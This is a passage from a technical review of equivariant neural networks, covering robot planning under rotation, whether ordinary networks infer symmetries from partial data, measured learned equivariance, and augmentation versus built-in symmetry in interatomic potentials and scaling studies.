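In closed-loop control, a robot acts, observes the result and plans again. Wang's planner generates many random sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and carries out the first action of the best sequence.

Suppose the planner limits each coordinate of a push to between −1 and 1. The longest push it allows is 1.41 along a diagonal, but only 1 along an axis. If the best plan uses a diagonal push of 1.41 and we turn the task by 45 degrees, the same push points along an axis and exceeds the limit. The planner then has to choose a different push, even if the model's forecasts turn correctly with the task. Limiting the push's length instead avoids this problem, because length does not depend on the axes. The planner's random proposals must also be equally likely in every direction.

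Wang tested both kinds of planner on 48 tasks in which the simulated robot had to turn a block to a given angle. With the equivariant planner, the equivariant model missed the angle by 7.28 degrees on average in every orientation, and no task's result changed by more than 0.0001 degrees between orientations. The ordinary model's average miss grew by 3.68 degrees in unseen orientations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 6.02). To get this close agreement for the equivariant model, Wang also rotated the planner's random proposals with the task. With fresh random proposals, its results would agree across orientations only on average.

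With the planner that limited each coordinate separately, the equivariant model's result changed by up to 34 degrees on individual tasks. These changes largely cancelled out, and the average change of −0.71 degrees was too small to distinguish from zero.

Augmentation, which here meant training on all rotations, removed most, but not all, of the ordinary model's disadvantage in closed-loop control. In a 3D version of the test, the ordinary model's angle error was 1.40 times as large in unseen orientations as in the original one. Augmentation reduced this ratio to 1.07 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.12). The equivariant model's ratio was 1.00.

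In a harder 3D task, the planner received only the goal's internal code. With the equivariant model, it covered about 53 per cent of the rotation needed and finished 16.1 degrees from the goal in all five orientations tested. With the ordinary model, it finished 15.2 degrees away in the original orientation, and between 14.0 and 48.7 degrees away in the other four.

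## Can an ordinary network infer a symmetry from partial examples?

Ordinary networks do not reliably infer a symmetry from partial examples. Most of the evidence suggests that they recognise an object in an orientation missing from training only if the new view resembles views they were trained on. This matters because real data rarely show every object from every side. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, give the example of a child who turns toys every way but sees heavy furniture in only a few positions. The toys are enough to suggest that turning an object does not change what it is. The question is whether a network that learns this for some objects applies it to the others.

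### One missing pose

Perin and Deny tested this with handwritten digits. They made eight copies of each image, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, and removed the upright copies of one digit, such as the 5s. The training set still contained 5s at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight. They trained a network of dense layers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on these images, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

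All three networks were about as accurate on new pictures in familiar poses as on their training data, but much less accurate on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) did not help. The researchers looked for grokking, in which a network that has fitted its training data for a long time suddenly starts to get new examples right, but saw no sign of it.

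Part of the gap may be unavoidable, because an upright 6 looks much like a 9 turned by 180 degrees. When the upright 6s are missing, the training set still contains those rotated 9s, labeled "9". However, this affects only two of the ten digits.

All three networks improved with more angles, and with enough angles they classified the missing pose correctly. This does not show that they had learned what a rotation is. The nearest training copies of an upright 5 are 45 degrees away with eight angles, but would be less than 6 degrees away with 64. At that spacing, a network could get the missing picture right just by giving similar pictures the same label.

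### Why the missing pose is hard

Perin and Deny explain these results with the theory of very wide networks. As the number of units in each layer goes to infinity, training a network by gradient descent becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts an answer from the similarity between examples. The kernel is the function that measures this similarity. For a wide network, two pictures are similar if a training step on one also strongly changes the output for the other. The network's design determines the kernel, and training does not change it.

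Four pictures are enough to show how the method works. Take two digits, A and B, each upright and upside down, and label A as +1 and B as −1. Every picture has a similarity of 1 to itself. Let p be the similarity between a digit and its own upside-down copy, and q the similarity between any picture of A and any picture of B. Now leave out the upright A. Kernel regression gives each of the other three pictures a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of similarities reproduces the training labels. If the upside-down A has weight a and each picture of B has weight b, then

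a + 2qb = 1 and qa + (1 + p)b = −1.

The prediction for the missing picture is pa + 2qb. The correct value is +1, but any positive prediction gives the right digit.

| Similarity to own copy (p) | Similarity to other digit (q) | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

In the first row, the upright A is more similar to the pictures of B than to its own upside-down copy, and the method labels it B. Making the digits more distinct or the copies more alike corrects the label. The method never uses the fact that a half-turn relates the two pictures of B, just as it relates the two pictures of A.

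Perin and Deny derive a general formula for the error, using the pattern in the table of similarities. If we list the pictures in the order A upright, B upright, A upside down, B upside down, the table is

[1, q, p, q]
[q, 1, q, p]
[p, q, 1, q]
[q, p, q, 1].

Each row is the row above, shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. A table with this property is a circulant matrix. Multiplying a circulant matrix by a regular wave only rescales the wave, and the scaling factor is called an eigenvalue. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 1 + p + 2q. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which matches the correct labels, has the eigenvalue 1 + p − 2q. The two patterns in between both have the eigenvalue 1 − p. The error on the missing picture is

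(1 / eigenvalue of the alternating pattern) ÷ (average of 1 / eigenvalue over all patterns).

For the first row of the results, this is 5 ÷ 1.99, or 2.51.

In the formula, the error depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the spacing of the copies along each orbit. If the classes are further apart, q is smaller and the alternating pattern's eigenvalue is larger, so the top of the fraction shrinks. If the copies along an orbit are closer together, p is nearer to 1, so 1 − p shrinks and the bottom of the fraction grows. Either change reduces the error. With more than two angles, denser sampling makes the nearest copies of a picture more similar, which explains why it helped the real networks.

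An invariant network corresponds to p = 1, because it treats all copies of a picture as identical. Its error is zero, as long as it can tell A from B. Perin and Deny prove the corresponding result for convolutional networks with global average pooling under cyclic shifts.

### How far the theory applies

The similarities between real digits do not form an exact circulant matrix, because some pairs of digits are closer together than others and some digits change more when rotated. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the entries along each diagonal. They acknowledge that this step has no justification in advance, but the formula still predicted the errors of infinitely wide dense networks well on pairs of digits. They then extended the formula to all ten classes, with 13 examples of each digit, and compared it with an ordinary trained network. For both the formula and the network, accuracy on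 the missing pose rose gradually as the number of angles increased. If the network had discovered the symmetry, its accuracy would probably have jumped suddenly.

The formula worked less well for a convolutional network with global average pooling. This network had very low errors on rotated digits, although its design guarantees invariance only to shifts. Perin and Deny suggest that small patches of a digit look similar after a rotation, so averaging over patches makes the rotated copies more alike. A version whose filters did not overlap failed on some pairs.

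Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not built into their design. Their theory cannot fully support this conclusion, because it assumes infinitely wide networks, trained from scratch, whose kernel stays fixed. The kernel of a real network changes during training, so in principle rotated copies could become more similar. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule this out for other datasets, designs or starting weights. Their experiments show that it did not happen enough to matter in three kinds of network trained on digits.

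### Which unseen orientations can networks reach?

Rotations in 3D are more informative, because some new views of an object are much more like the old ones than others. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one type, such as 50 aeroplanes. The training pictures showed between 10 and 40 of the objects in all orientations. They showed the others turned fully about one axis but by less than 15 degrees either way about the other two. The total number of pictures stayed at 200,000.

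After training, the networks identified every object almost perfectly in the orientations they had seen. On the partly seen objects, they also did better than guessing, which would be right 2 per cent of the time, in three kinds of new orientation:

- Orientations a small turn away from a familiar one.
- Orientations that look like a familiar picture turned in its own plane.
- Orientations with a familiar outline, such as an aeroplane seen from behind after training on views from the front.

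In all other orientations, accuracy was at or below chance. It can fall below chance if the network associates those orientations with the fully seen objects, because it has seen only those objects in them.

A formula based on these three rules predicted how accuracy varied between orientations, with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. The pattern was similar for cars and for asymmetric objects made of cubes, and across four types of network, including a vision transformer. Training the network on ImageNet photographs first made no meaningful difference.

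Replacing some partly seen objects with fully seen ones improved accuracy on the remaining partly seen objects, mainly for rotations in the picture's plane. It helped even when the fully seen objects were aeroplanes and the partly seen ones were made of cubes. So the networks transferred something from one object to another, but not a general rule about rotation in space.

Cooper and colleagues looked for the source of this transfer in the last layer before the output. For each unit, they compared its average activation a in familiar orientations with its average activation b in new ones, using the score

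1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

A unit with activations of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.8, and a unit that is equally active in both scores 1. Scores were higher in the orientations that the networks could handle. Networks with high scores on the fully seen objects also had high scores on the partly seen ones. The researchers infer that units learn to detect parts, such as a type of wing, from many angles on the fully seen objects, and then detect similar parts on the partly seen ones. This evidence is correlational, because they did not switch off these units to see whether accuracy fell.

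Networks succeeded with rotations in the picture's plane in Cooper and colleagues' study but failed on one in the digit experiment. Two differences between the experiments may explain this. Cooper and colleagues used thousands of views of each object instead of eight fixed angles, and dense angles also led to success with digits. They also used a lower standard for success, counting an orientation as reachable if accuracy was only somewhat better than guessing.

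### A transformer that went beyond its training range

The strongest evidence that an ordinary network can extend a symmetry comes from point clouds. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer to recognise ten types of object from the coordinates of their points. They moved, turned or rescaled the objects by small amounts during training, then tested the network on larger changes of the same kind, all outside the training range.

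The transformer stayed largely invariant in the new range. It was almost as accurate on rotations as PointNet, which has a module for aligning its input, and slightly more accurate than PointNet on large shifts. DeepSets is a simpler network that processes each point separately and then combines the results, and its accuracy fell almost to chance on large shifts.

The transformer's attention mechanism helps to explain the result for rotations. To decide how much point i should draw on point j, a transformer computes a score of the form

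xᵢᵀ B xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the lists of numbers for the two points and training determines the matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two positions, which no rotation changes. Training therefore only has to bring B close to this simple form for the scores to be almost the same at every angle. A milder condition is enough, because the next step depends only on the differences between a point's scores. In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights barely changed when Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated new objects.

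Unlike in the digit experiment, the network saw all ten types of object transformed, so it did not need to transfer a symmetry from some classes to others. Its input also consisted of coordinates rather than pixels, and rotation leaves the dot products between coordinates unchanged. Rotating a picture moves brightness values from one pixel to another, so comparing pairs of pixels with dot products would not give the same shortcut. The successful tests used only one type of transformation at a time. Even when the training and test ranges were the same, rotations and shifts together were harder for the transformer to learn than either alone.

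### Rotated copies inside trained networks

Image networks also develop some symmetry without any special design. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Many of its units detect the same feature at different angles. For example, it has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. If we rotate a picture that activates one of them, the activity moves to another detector. The four outputs of a group-convolution layer behave in approximately the same way after a quarter-turn.

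The weights between layers have the same symmetry. A late detector for one orientation has positive weights from the early detectors for that orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite one. The weights for the next orientation form nearly the same pattern, rotated. A group-convolution network has this relationship by design, but InceptionV1 learned it from photographs and had to learn each copy separately. According to *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026), a convolutional network trained on rotated pictures must learn edge detectors at many orientations, while a rotation-invariant network needs to learn only one.

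The symmetry in InceptionV1 is incomplete. Some families lack a copy at one of the angles, and rotated copies become less common in the middle layers. There, Olah and colleagues found many mirror-image pairs instead, such as detectors for dog heads facing left and right. We would expect this if the network learns the variations in its training pictures. Edges and curves occur at every angle in photographs, but dogs face left or right far more often than they appear upside down.

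### The role of the training data

If the data determine which symmetries a network learns, training on ordinary photographs should increase its invariance to some transformations but not others. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) tested this by comparing trained networks with untrained ones. Its invariance score is (b − d)/b, where d is the distance between a network's internal descriptions of a picture and of its transformed copy, and b is the distance between its descriptions of two unrelated pictures. The score is 1 if the transformation leaves the description unchanged and 0 if the copy's description is as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be.

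Training on ImageNet raised the score for shifts but lowered it for rotations. Objects in ImageNet appear in many positions, but most are upright. Training with the usual random crops and mirror images raised the score for shifts only slightly further. A vision transformer scored slightly higher for shifts than ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that invariance comes mainly from the data. The opposite effects on shifts and rotations support this conclusion, but they did not retrain the networks on photographs with a different mix of orientations. Their vision transformer was also much larger than ResNet-18, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of design.

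### Measuring learned equivariance

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) reduces this problem with a larger comparison of 410 image classifiers of many designs and sizes. The Lie derivative measures how quickly a network departs from equivariance as a transformation begins. To calculate it, we move the input by a small amount t, move the output back by the same amount, subtract the original output and divide by t. The Lie derivative is the limit of this result as t goes to zero, and it is zero for an equivariant function. For the linear forecast whose weights sum to 0.9, shifting the inputs by t moves the output by 0.9t. Moving the output back by t leaves a difference of −0.1t, so the Lie derivative is −0.1.

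More accurate classifiers had smaller Lie derivatives for shifts, and the trend also held for shifts of up to 10 pixels. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly, and some transformers were more equivariant than many convolutional networks. Zhang's blurring reduced the equivariance error of one convolutional network, ResNet-50. In other networks, larger models, more training data and better training methods brought similar or greater reductions.

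Gruver and colleagues trace the remaining error mainly to aliasing. In transformers, the largest source is cutting the picture into patches. In convolutional networks, much of it comes from downsampling and activation functions. An activation function can create detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent, and this detail then moves by the wrong amount when the picture shifts.

Measurements inside the networks give a different ranking. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, checked whether each feature of a transformed picture matched a transformed feature of the original. By this measure, the intermediate layers of the convolutional networks they tested were more equivariant to shifts and rotations than those of the transformers. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, used a looser test, which measures how well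 a linear formula can recover the spatial information in the original picture's features from the features of a slightly shifted, rotated and rescaled copy. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. In the convolutional network ResNet-101, the score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In a vision transformer, it started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47.

These results are compatible with those of Gruver and colleagues, because a classifier's final answer can stay the same when the picture shifts even if its intermediate features do not shift neatly with it. Claims that transformers are more equivariant than convolutional networks therefore apply to the outputs of some trained models, not to every layer.

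Bruintjes and colleagues also found that rotating the training pictures may have little effect on the early layers. They trained a small convolutional network on digits that were either all upright or randomly rotated by quarter-turns, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because these look similar to rotated digits. The early and middle layers were about equally rotation-equivariant in both cases, and the difference appeared only near the output. Rotating the training pictures can therefore change a network's answers to rotated digits without making its earlier features more symmetric.

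### Why learned equivariance can stop at the edge of the data

An accurate network has to be nearly equivariant on familiar data, whatever its design. With y and gy again as the correct answers for x and gx, the triangle inequality gives

|f(gx) − g f(x)| ≤ |f(gx) − gy| + |f(x) − y|.

The left side is the equivariance error, and the right side is the sum of the network's errors on the two inputs. A forecaster that misses by at most 2 centimetres on both a throw and its rotated copy has an equivariance error of at most 4 centimetres. It could achieve this by learning the two throws separately, without any rule that connects them.

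If the rotated throw is unlike anything in the training data, the forecaster's error on it could be large, and the inequality then allows a large equivariance error too. So a network with a low equivariance error on familiar inputs can still fail on the missing pose of a digit or an aeroplane. The Lie derivative also describes only very small transformations of the pictures used in the measurement. A network could have a Lie derivative near zero for every upright photograph and still fail on photographs turned by 90 degrees.

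Gruver and colleagues found that the equivariance learned by classifiers trained on ImageNet was weaker on less familiar pictures. It was lower on new ImageNet photographs than on those used in training, and lower still on medical images of tissue and the retina. The gap was about as large for transformers as for convolutional networks.

The same researchers also trained a large vision transformer further on handwritten digits rotated to every angle, so no orientation was missing from the training data. It then misclassified 1.14 per cent of new rotated digits, while six networks designed to handle rotation misclassified between 0.68 and 2.28 per cent.

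## Can augmentation and scale replace built-in symmetry?

For rotations, augmentation and scale can largely replace built-in symmetry. An ordinary network trained on examples in every orientation can be as accurate as an equivariant one, although small rotation errors remain. Studies differ on how much extra computation this takes. In the small examples from earlier sections, training on rotated pictures removed most of an image classifier's extra mistakes, and training on all rotations lowered the error ratio of Wang's ordinary motion model to 1.06 in 2D. The evidence at larger scale comes mainly from chemistry, where researchers have trained both kinds of network on millions of structures.

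### The case for unconstrained networks

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. Its predecessor had strict equivariance constraints. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers of AlphaFold 3 found no benefit in an equivariant design and used an ordinary network with augmentation instead.

Some developers of interatomic potentials have made the same choice. An interatomic potential takes the positions and elements of a set of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each atom. The energy should be invariant under rotation and the forces equivariant. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate energies and forces but are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate their results.

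In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled up a network called PET (Point-Edge Transformer). PET receives only differences between atomic positions, so it handles translations exactly, but its design does not enforce rotation symmetry. It processes each atom's neighbours with an ordinary transformer, which current chips run efficiently.

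On a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, PET scored 0.924 and the best equivariant network, eSEN, scored 0.925. On seven sets of test molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven and lower force errors on five. PET trained for three times as many epochs, but each epoch took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the two networks needed about the same amount in total. These results show that an unconstrained network can compete with the best equivariant ones, but PET and eSEN differ in too many other ways to tell whether removing the built-in symmetry made PET better.

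Built-in symmetry can also limit what a network represents. The computation needed for tensor-product layers rises steeply with the highest degree of their features, so most equivariant networks stop at degree 4 or below. Suppose an atom has six equally distant neighbours, one in each direction along the x, y and z axes. The six direction vectors add up to zero, and the corresponding sums of degree 2 and 3 also cancel. Degree 4 is the lowest that shows how the neighbours are oriented. A network that keeps only degrees up to 3 therefore has no information about that orientation and can't recover it by multiplying its features together.

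*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on slightly distorted gold crystals, where each atom's surroundings have almost this symmetry. The networks had to predict electronic properties with parts of up to degree 6. When an equivariant network called MACE could reach a degree only by multiplying lower-degree features, its predictions for new crystals were often no better than predicting zero. With features up to degree 6, it predicted every part. PET also predicted every part, although its smallest version needed separate final layers for each degree. That version ran 1.7 times faster than a complete MACE network of the same size.

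### Which symmetries can a network learn from copies?

Bigi and colleagues estimate how many copies of a structure would teach a network each symmetry. They assume that the network needs examples about 0.1 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the furthest important neighbour is 4 ångströms from an atom, rotation can move it anywhere on a sphere with an area of

4π × 4² ≈ 201 square ångströms.

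At one copy for every 0.01 square ångströms, this takes about 20,000 copies. Covering translations in a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide, at a spacing of 0.1 ångströms, takes (10/0.1)³, or a million. No finite number of copies covers every translation of a molecule in open space. Listing 30 neighbours in every order would take about 10³² copies, while mirror symmetry needs only one extra copy.

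The figure for rotations is too low because it counts only the places that one neighbour can reach. With that neighbour fixed, the others can still rotate about the line joining it to the central atom. An atom 4 ångströms from this line travels about 25 ångströms in a full turn, or 250 steps of 0.1 ångströms. This multiplies the figure by 250, giving about 5 million copies, more than for translations in the crystal cell.

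So the number of copies alone does not explain why networks can learn rotations in practice. As Bigi and colleagues note, large datasets help because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The set of rotations is also bounded, so random copies eventually cover it. Designers rarely need augmentation for translations, because subtracting positions removes their effect exactly.

### What error remains after augmentation?

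Suppose we rotate an input by g, run the network, and rotate its output back. Call the result z(g). For an exactly equivariant network, z(g) is the same for every g. For other networks it varies, and we can call its average over all rotations m. If y is the correct answer, then

average of |z(g) − y|² = |m − y|² + average of |z(g) − m|².

The first term on the right is an error the network makes regardless of orientation. The second comes from the dependence on orientation, and its square root is one measure of the equivariance error.

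In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to a PET network after 2,000 epochs of training with random rotations. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10 per cent for energies, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stresses (the forces per unit area in a material). Because the errors add as squares, the 31 per cent ratio for forces means that equivariance error accounts for only about a tenth of the squared error. Removing it would reduce the typical force error by about 5 per cent.

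As in frame averaging, averaging over rotated copies of the input after training removes most of the error that depends on orientation, because it replaces z(g) with an approximation of m. Bigi and colleagues did this for the crystal benchmark, and it made a significant difference only to the predicted positions of the atoms. In a simulation that moves atoms in many small steps, rotating the atoms randomly before each step takes less computation. If the orientation were fixed, the network's errors could push the atoms in the same wrong direction at every step. Random rotations tend to make these errors cancel.

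These measurements come from inputs similar to the training data. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) found in *On Genuine Invariance Learning Without Weight-Tying* that the invariance a network learns depends strongly on its training data, even when the network correctly classifies every rotated copy of a familiar input. The invariance becomes unreliable when inputs differ from the training data.

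### How does PET learn rotation?

Domina and colleagues measured what share of each layer's features behaves like each degree under rotation. They also separated features by whether they change sign when every position is reflected through the origin. Two vectors v and w change sign under this reflection, but their cross product v × w is a pseudovector and does not, because the two sign changes cancel. The product u · (v × w), where u is a third vector, is a pseudoscalar, a number that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under the reflection.

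PET's inputs are distances, which have degree 0, and vectors between atoms, which have degree 1. Its first layers process each neighbour separately. They create some features of higher degree but no pseudovectors, which require at least two vectors. The attention layers combine neighbours and produce weak pseudovectors. When PET adds up the outputs of its main blocks, most features above degree 2 and most of the pseudo features disappear. The final nonlinear layers create a richer mixture again. A last linear layer then picks out the part that each output needs, but it can't create a degree that is missing from its input.

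The network learned these patterns in stages. For about the first 20 epochs, even the force predictions were mostly invariant under rotation. Their degree-1 part then grew suddenly and became dominant. The degree-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 epochs.

Two harder tasks show how the starting features limit learning. In one, PET had to compute a pseudoscalar from 1,000 distorted copies of a small molecule. Its error hardly changed for about 120 epochs, then fell steeply as pseudo features appeared in several layers. In the other, PET had to predict only the degree-8 part of a molecule's electron density, and made no progress in 2,000 epochs. Its outputs shrank towards zero, which lowered the equivariance error because a vector of zeros is the same in every frame, but the predictions were useless. Adding inputs up to degree 4 or degree 8 solved the problem, but adding them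 only up to degree 2 did not.

Abbott and colleagues found that PET could learn less extreme targets without extra inputs, including electron densities with parts of every degree from 0 to 4. Increasing the network from 2.8 million to 64.9 million weights reduced both its equivariance error and the rest of its error, but did not remove its dependence on orientation. For the degree-3 and degree-4 parts of the density, the equivariance error fell to between a third and a quarter of its original size, but the rest of the error fell almost as much, so the equivariance error was still at least half as large as the rest.

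### Why can a group of networks be equivariant?

The average of many augmented networks can be equivariant even if none of them is. Suppose that for any weights w and rotation g, there are rotated weights gw with

f(x; gw) = g f(g⁻¹x; w).

Let gw be a network's weights w after a rotation g. If a layer multiplies vectors by a matrix W, for example, the rotated matrix is gWg⁻¹. Suppose the random starting weights are as likely to be gw as w, and the training data contain every rotation equally often. Then if gradient descent turns w into trained weights v, it turns gw into gv. All rotated versions of a trained network are therefore equally likely, and averaging the trained networks over all starting weights gives an equivariant function.

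Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average prediction of infinitely wide networks trained with augmentation is equivariant throughout training and for all inputs, including those unlike the training data. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles Provably Learn Equivariance through Data Augmentation*, removed the assumption of infinite width, as long as the network's design is compatible with the group. An L-shaped convolution filter, for example, is not compatible with quarter-turns, because a turned L covers different grid cells. Both results require augmentation over the whole group and an average over infinitely many networks, and neither guarantees accuracy.

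The equivariance error of a group of N networks should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so eight networks should reduce it by a factor of about 2.8. Abbott and colleagues observed this trend when they trained groups of up to eight PET networks to predict how electrons shield atomic nuclei from a magnetic field. The computation needed to train and run the networks rose almost in proportion to N. Sharing all the main layers between the networks saved computation but brought almost no reduction in error, because the networks then made similar mistakes. Sharing only the first part of those layers kept some of the reduction in error.

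### Scaling with colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues tested whether equivariance still helps with more data and computation. They compared an ordinary transformer with their equivariant geometric-algebra transformer on simulated collisions. Each scene contained 3 to 10 rigid objects with surfaces made of triangles. Each network received the scene at two moments and predicted the position of every triangle corner at a third. The direction of gravity was an input that rotated with the scene.

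The first experiment fixed the training computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the amount of distinct data by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant network was much more accurate than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when the networks trained for thousands of epochs. It made no difference when each example appeared only once, because a rotated version of a new scene is no more informative than the new scene.

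In the second experiment, data were practically unlimited, and training used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, the researchers tried several ways of dividing the computation between a larger network and longer training. The lowest errors followed

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268, equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236,

where C is the number of operations. The equivariant network's mean squared error was about half the ordinary network's over the whole range. By these formulas, the ratio between the two errors falls from 2.3 to 1.8, but the uncertainty in the exponents is large enough that the gap may not have narrowed at all.

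To halve its error, the ordinary network would need about 13 times as many operations (2^(1/0.268)). This is a large advantage for the equivariant network, but, as noted earlier, networks with the same number of operations could differ up to tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used its hardware less efficiently, so its advantage in hours of training could be small. Better software might recover some of the lost advantage.

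### Scaling with atomic forces

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the gap between models with and without built-in rotation symmetry grew with computation. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures, showing each structure once. One kind of potential had no built-in rotation symmetry. The other three were GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles; EGNN, which uses vectors; and eSEN, which uses features of degree 2 and above.

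The error fell in proportion to 1/C^γ, where the exponent γ was 0.142 for the unconstrained network, 0.173 for EGNN, 0.255 for GemNet-OC and 0.403 for eSEN. With ten times as much computation, the unconstrained network's error would fall by 28 per cent and eSEN's by 60 per cent. The exponents followed the same order when the researchers measured training time instead of operations, so the result holds even though equivariant operations are slow.

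Augmentation did not change the exponent. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted when trained for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of the data. With random rotations, its error followed almost the same curve as when it trained on new data, and eSEN's lead kept growing. Averaging over rotated copies at test time lowered the unconstrained network's error by a roughly constant factor, and the benefit levelled off after a few copies.

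These networks differ in more than symmetry. EGNN and GemNet-OC both respect rotation symmetry, yet their exponents differ by 0.082, more than the 0.031 between EGNN and the unconstrained network. GemNet-OC lets each message depend on four atoms at once, which may explain part of its advantage. Raising eSEN's highest degree from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although both versions were equivariant. The unconstrained network was a simple design that got worse with more layers, and the researchers had given up on ordinary transformers because training was unstable. PET's results suggest that a better unconstrained design could do much better, but Bigi and colleagues did not measure PET's scaling exponent.

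### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies describe the error with the formula

A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. A larger α means that the error falls faster as the network grows, and a larger β means that it falls faster with more data. If computation is proportional to N times D and we divide it optimally, the compute exponent γ satisfies

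1/γ = 1/α + 1/β.

| Study and network | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, ordinary | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| Collisions, equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Forces, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| Forces, EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| Forces, GemNet-OC | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| Forces, eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

(Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted γ separately, so their values match the formula only approximately.)

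In the collision study, equivariance roughly doubled the data exponent but reduced the size exponent by more than half. These changes almost cancelled, so networks with and without equivariance had nearly equal compute exponents. In the force study, the equivariant networks had higher exponents for both size and data, so their lead grew with scale.

The low size exponent in the collision study may come from the task. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network needs few weights to represent free flight and gravity, so even a small version does well. Detecting collisions precisely takes many more ordinary features, and the equivariant design may help less there. The collision study compared two transformers, while the networks in the force study differed more in design, so the collision study is better evidence about the effect of symmetry itself. The force study is better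 evidence that some equivariant designs scale well for chemistry. Neither study shows what happens at much larger scales. The largest training runs in the collision study used about a millionth of the computation of the largest language models of 2024.

### Can training reward symmetry directly?

Besides adding rotated examples, one can penalise a network for breaking the symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty based on five rotated copies of each structure. This slightly improved the data exponent but not the compute exponent, and each training step required six times as much compute.

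In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer alongside a small second network that learns to predict how the transformer's internal features should change when the molecule rotates. Training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual changes. After five epochs on 4 million molecules, the smallest transformer's average force error was 147 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per ångström, compared with 180 for a version with ordinary augmentation. For the largest transformers, the errors were 58 with the penalty and 485 without it.

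The large gap is weak evidence against augmentation. The largest augmented transformer did much worse than the smallest one, which suggests that five epochs were too few for it. The researchers trained the version with the penalty for 80 epochs, but not the augmented one. The largest transformer trained that way had a force error of 14.7, while five versions of eSEN and GemNet-OC had errors between 6.8 and 13.0. Its energy error was within their range. It processed about 25,000 atoms per second, compared with 15,000 for a small eSEN network.

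### An audit of 64 atomic models

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 trained models for properties that any correct energy function must have. To test rotation, they rotated 13-atom clusters in eight random ways for each of ten elements, then measured how much the predicted energy changed and how far the predicted forces were from rotating with the cluster.

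Most families with built-in rotation symmetry, including MACE, scored above 0.98 out of 1. Three unconstrained families, PET, ORB and AllScAIP, scored close to zero. Some models were in between, such as MatterSim, whose two sizes scored 0.82 and 0.90.

The scores make small errors look large. If d_E is the average energy change in meV and d_F is the average force error in meV per ångström, the score is

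e^−(d_E + d_F).

| d_E + d_F | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

A model can therefore score zero even if its rotation errors are smaller than its ordinary errors. If its typical force error is 20 meV per ångström and 31 per cent of that depends on orientation, the ratio Domina and colleagues found for PET, its rotation error is about 6 meV per ångström. That gives a score of 0.002 even if the energy does not change. A rotation error a hundred times larger would also give a score that rounds to zero. The score can confirm exact symmetry, but it can't show whether a larger error is harmful.

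Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated training structures to improve low scores. PET already trains with random rotations, so adding more may not bring its score close to 1.

A perfect rotation score doesn't make a model reliable either. A MACE model trained further on 572 structures of molybdenum disulfide kept its exact symmetry and had the lowest force error of three such models on new structures of that material. But in a simulation of a sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin using this model, the temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation failed at step 140.

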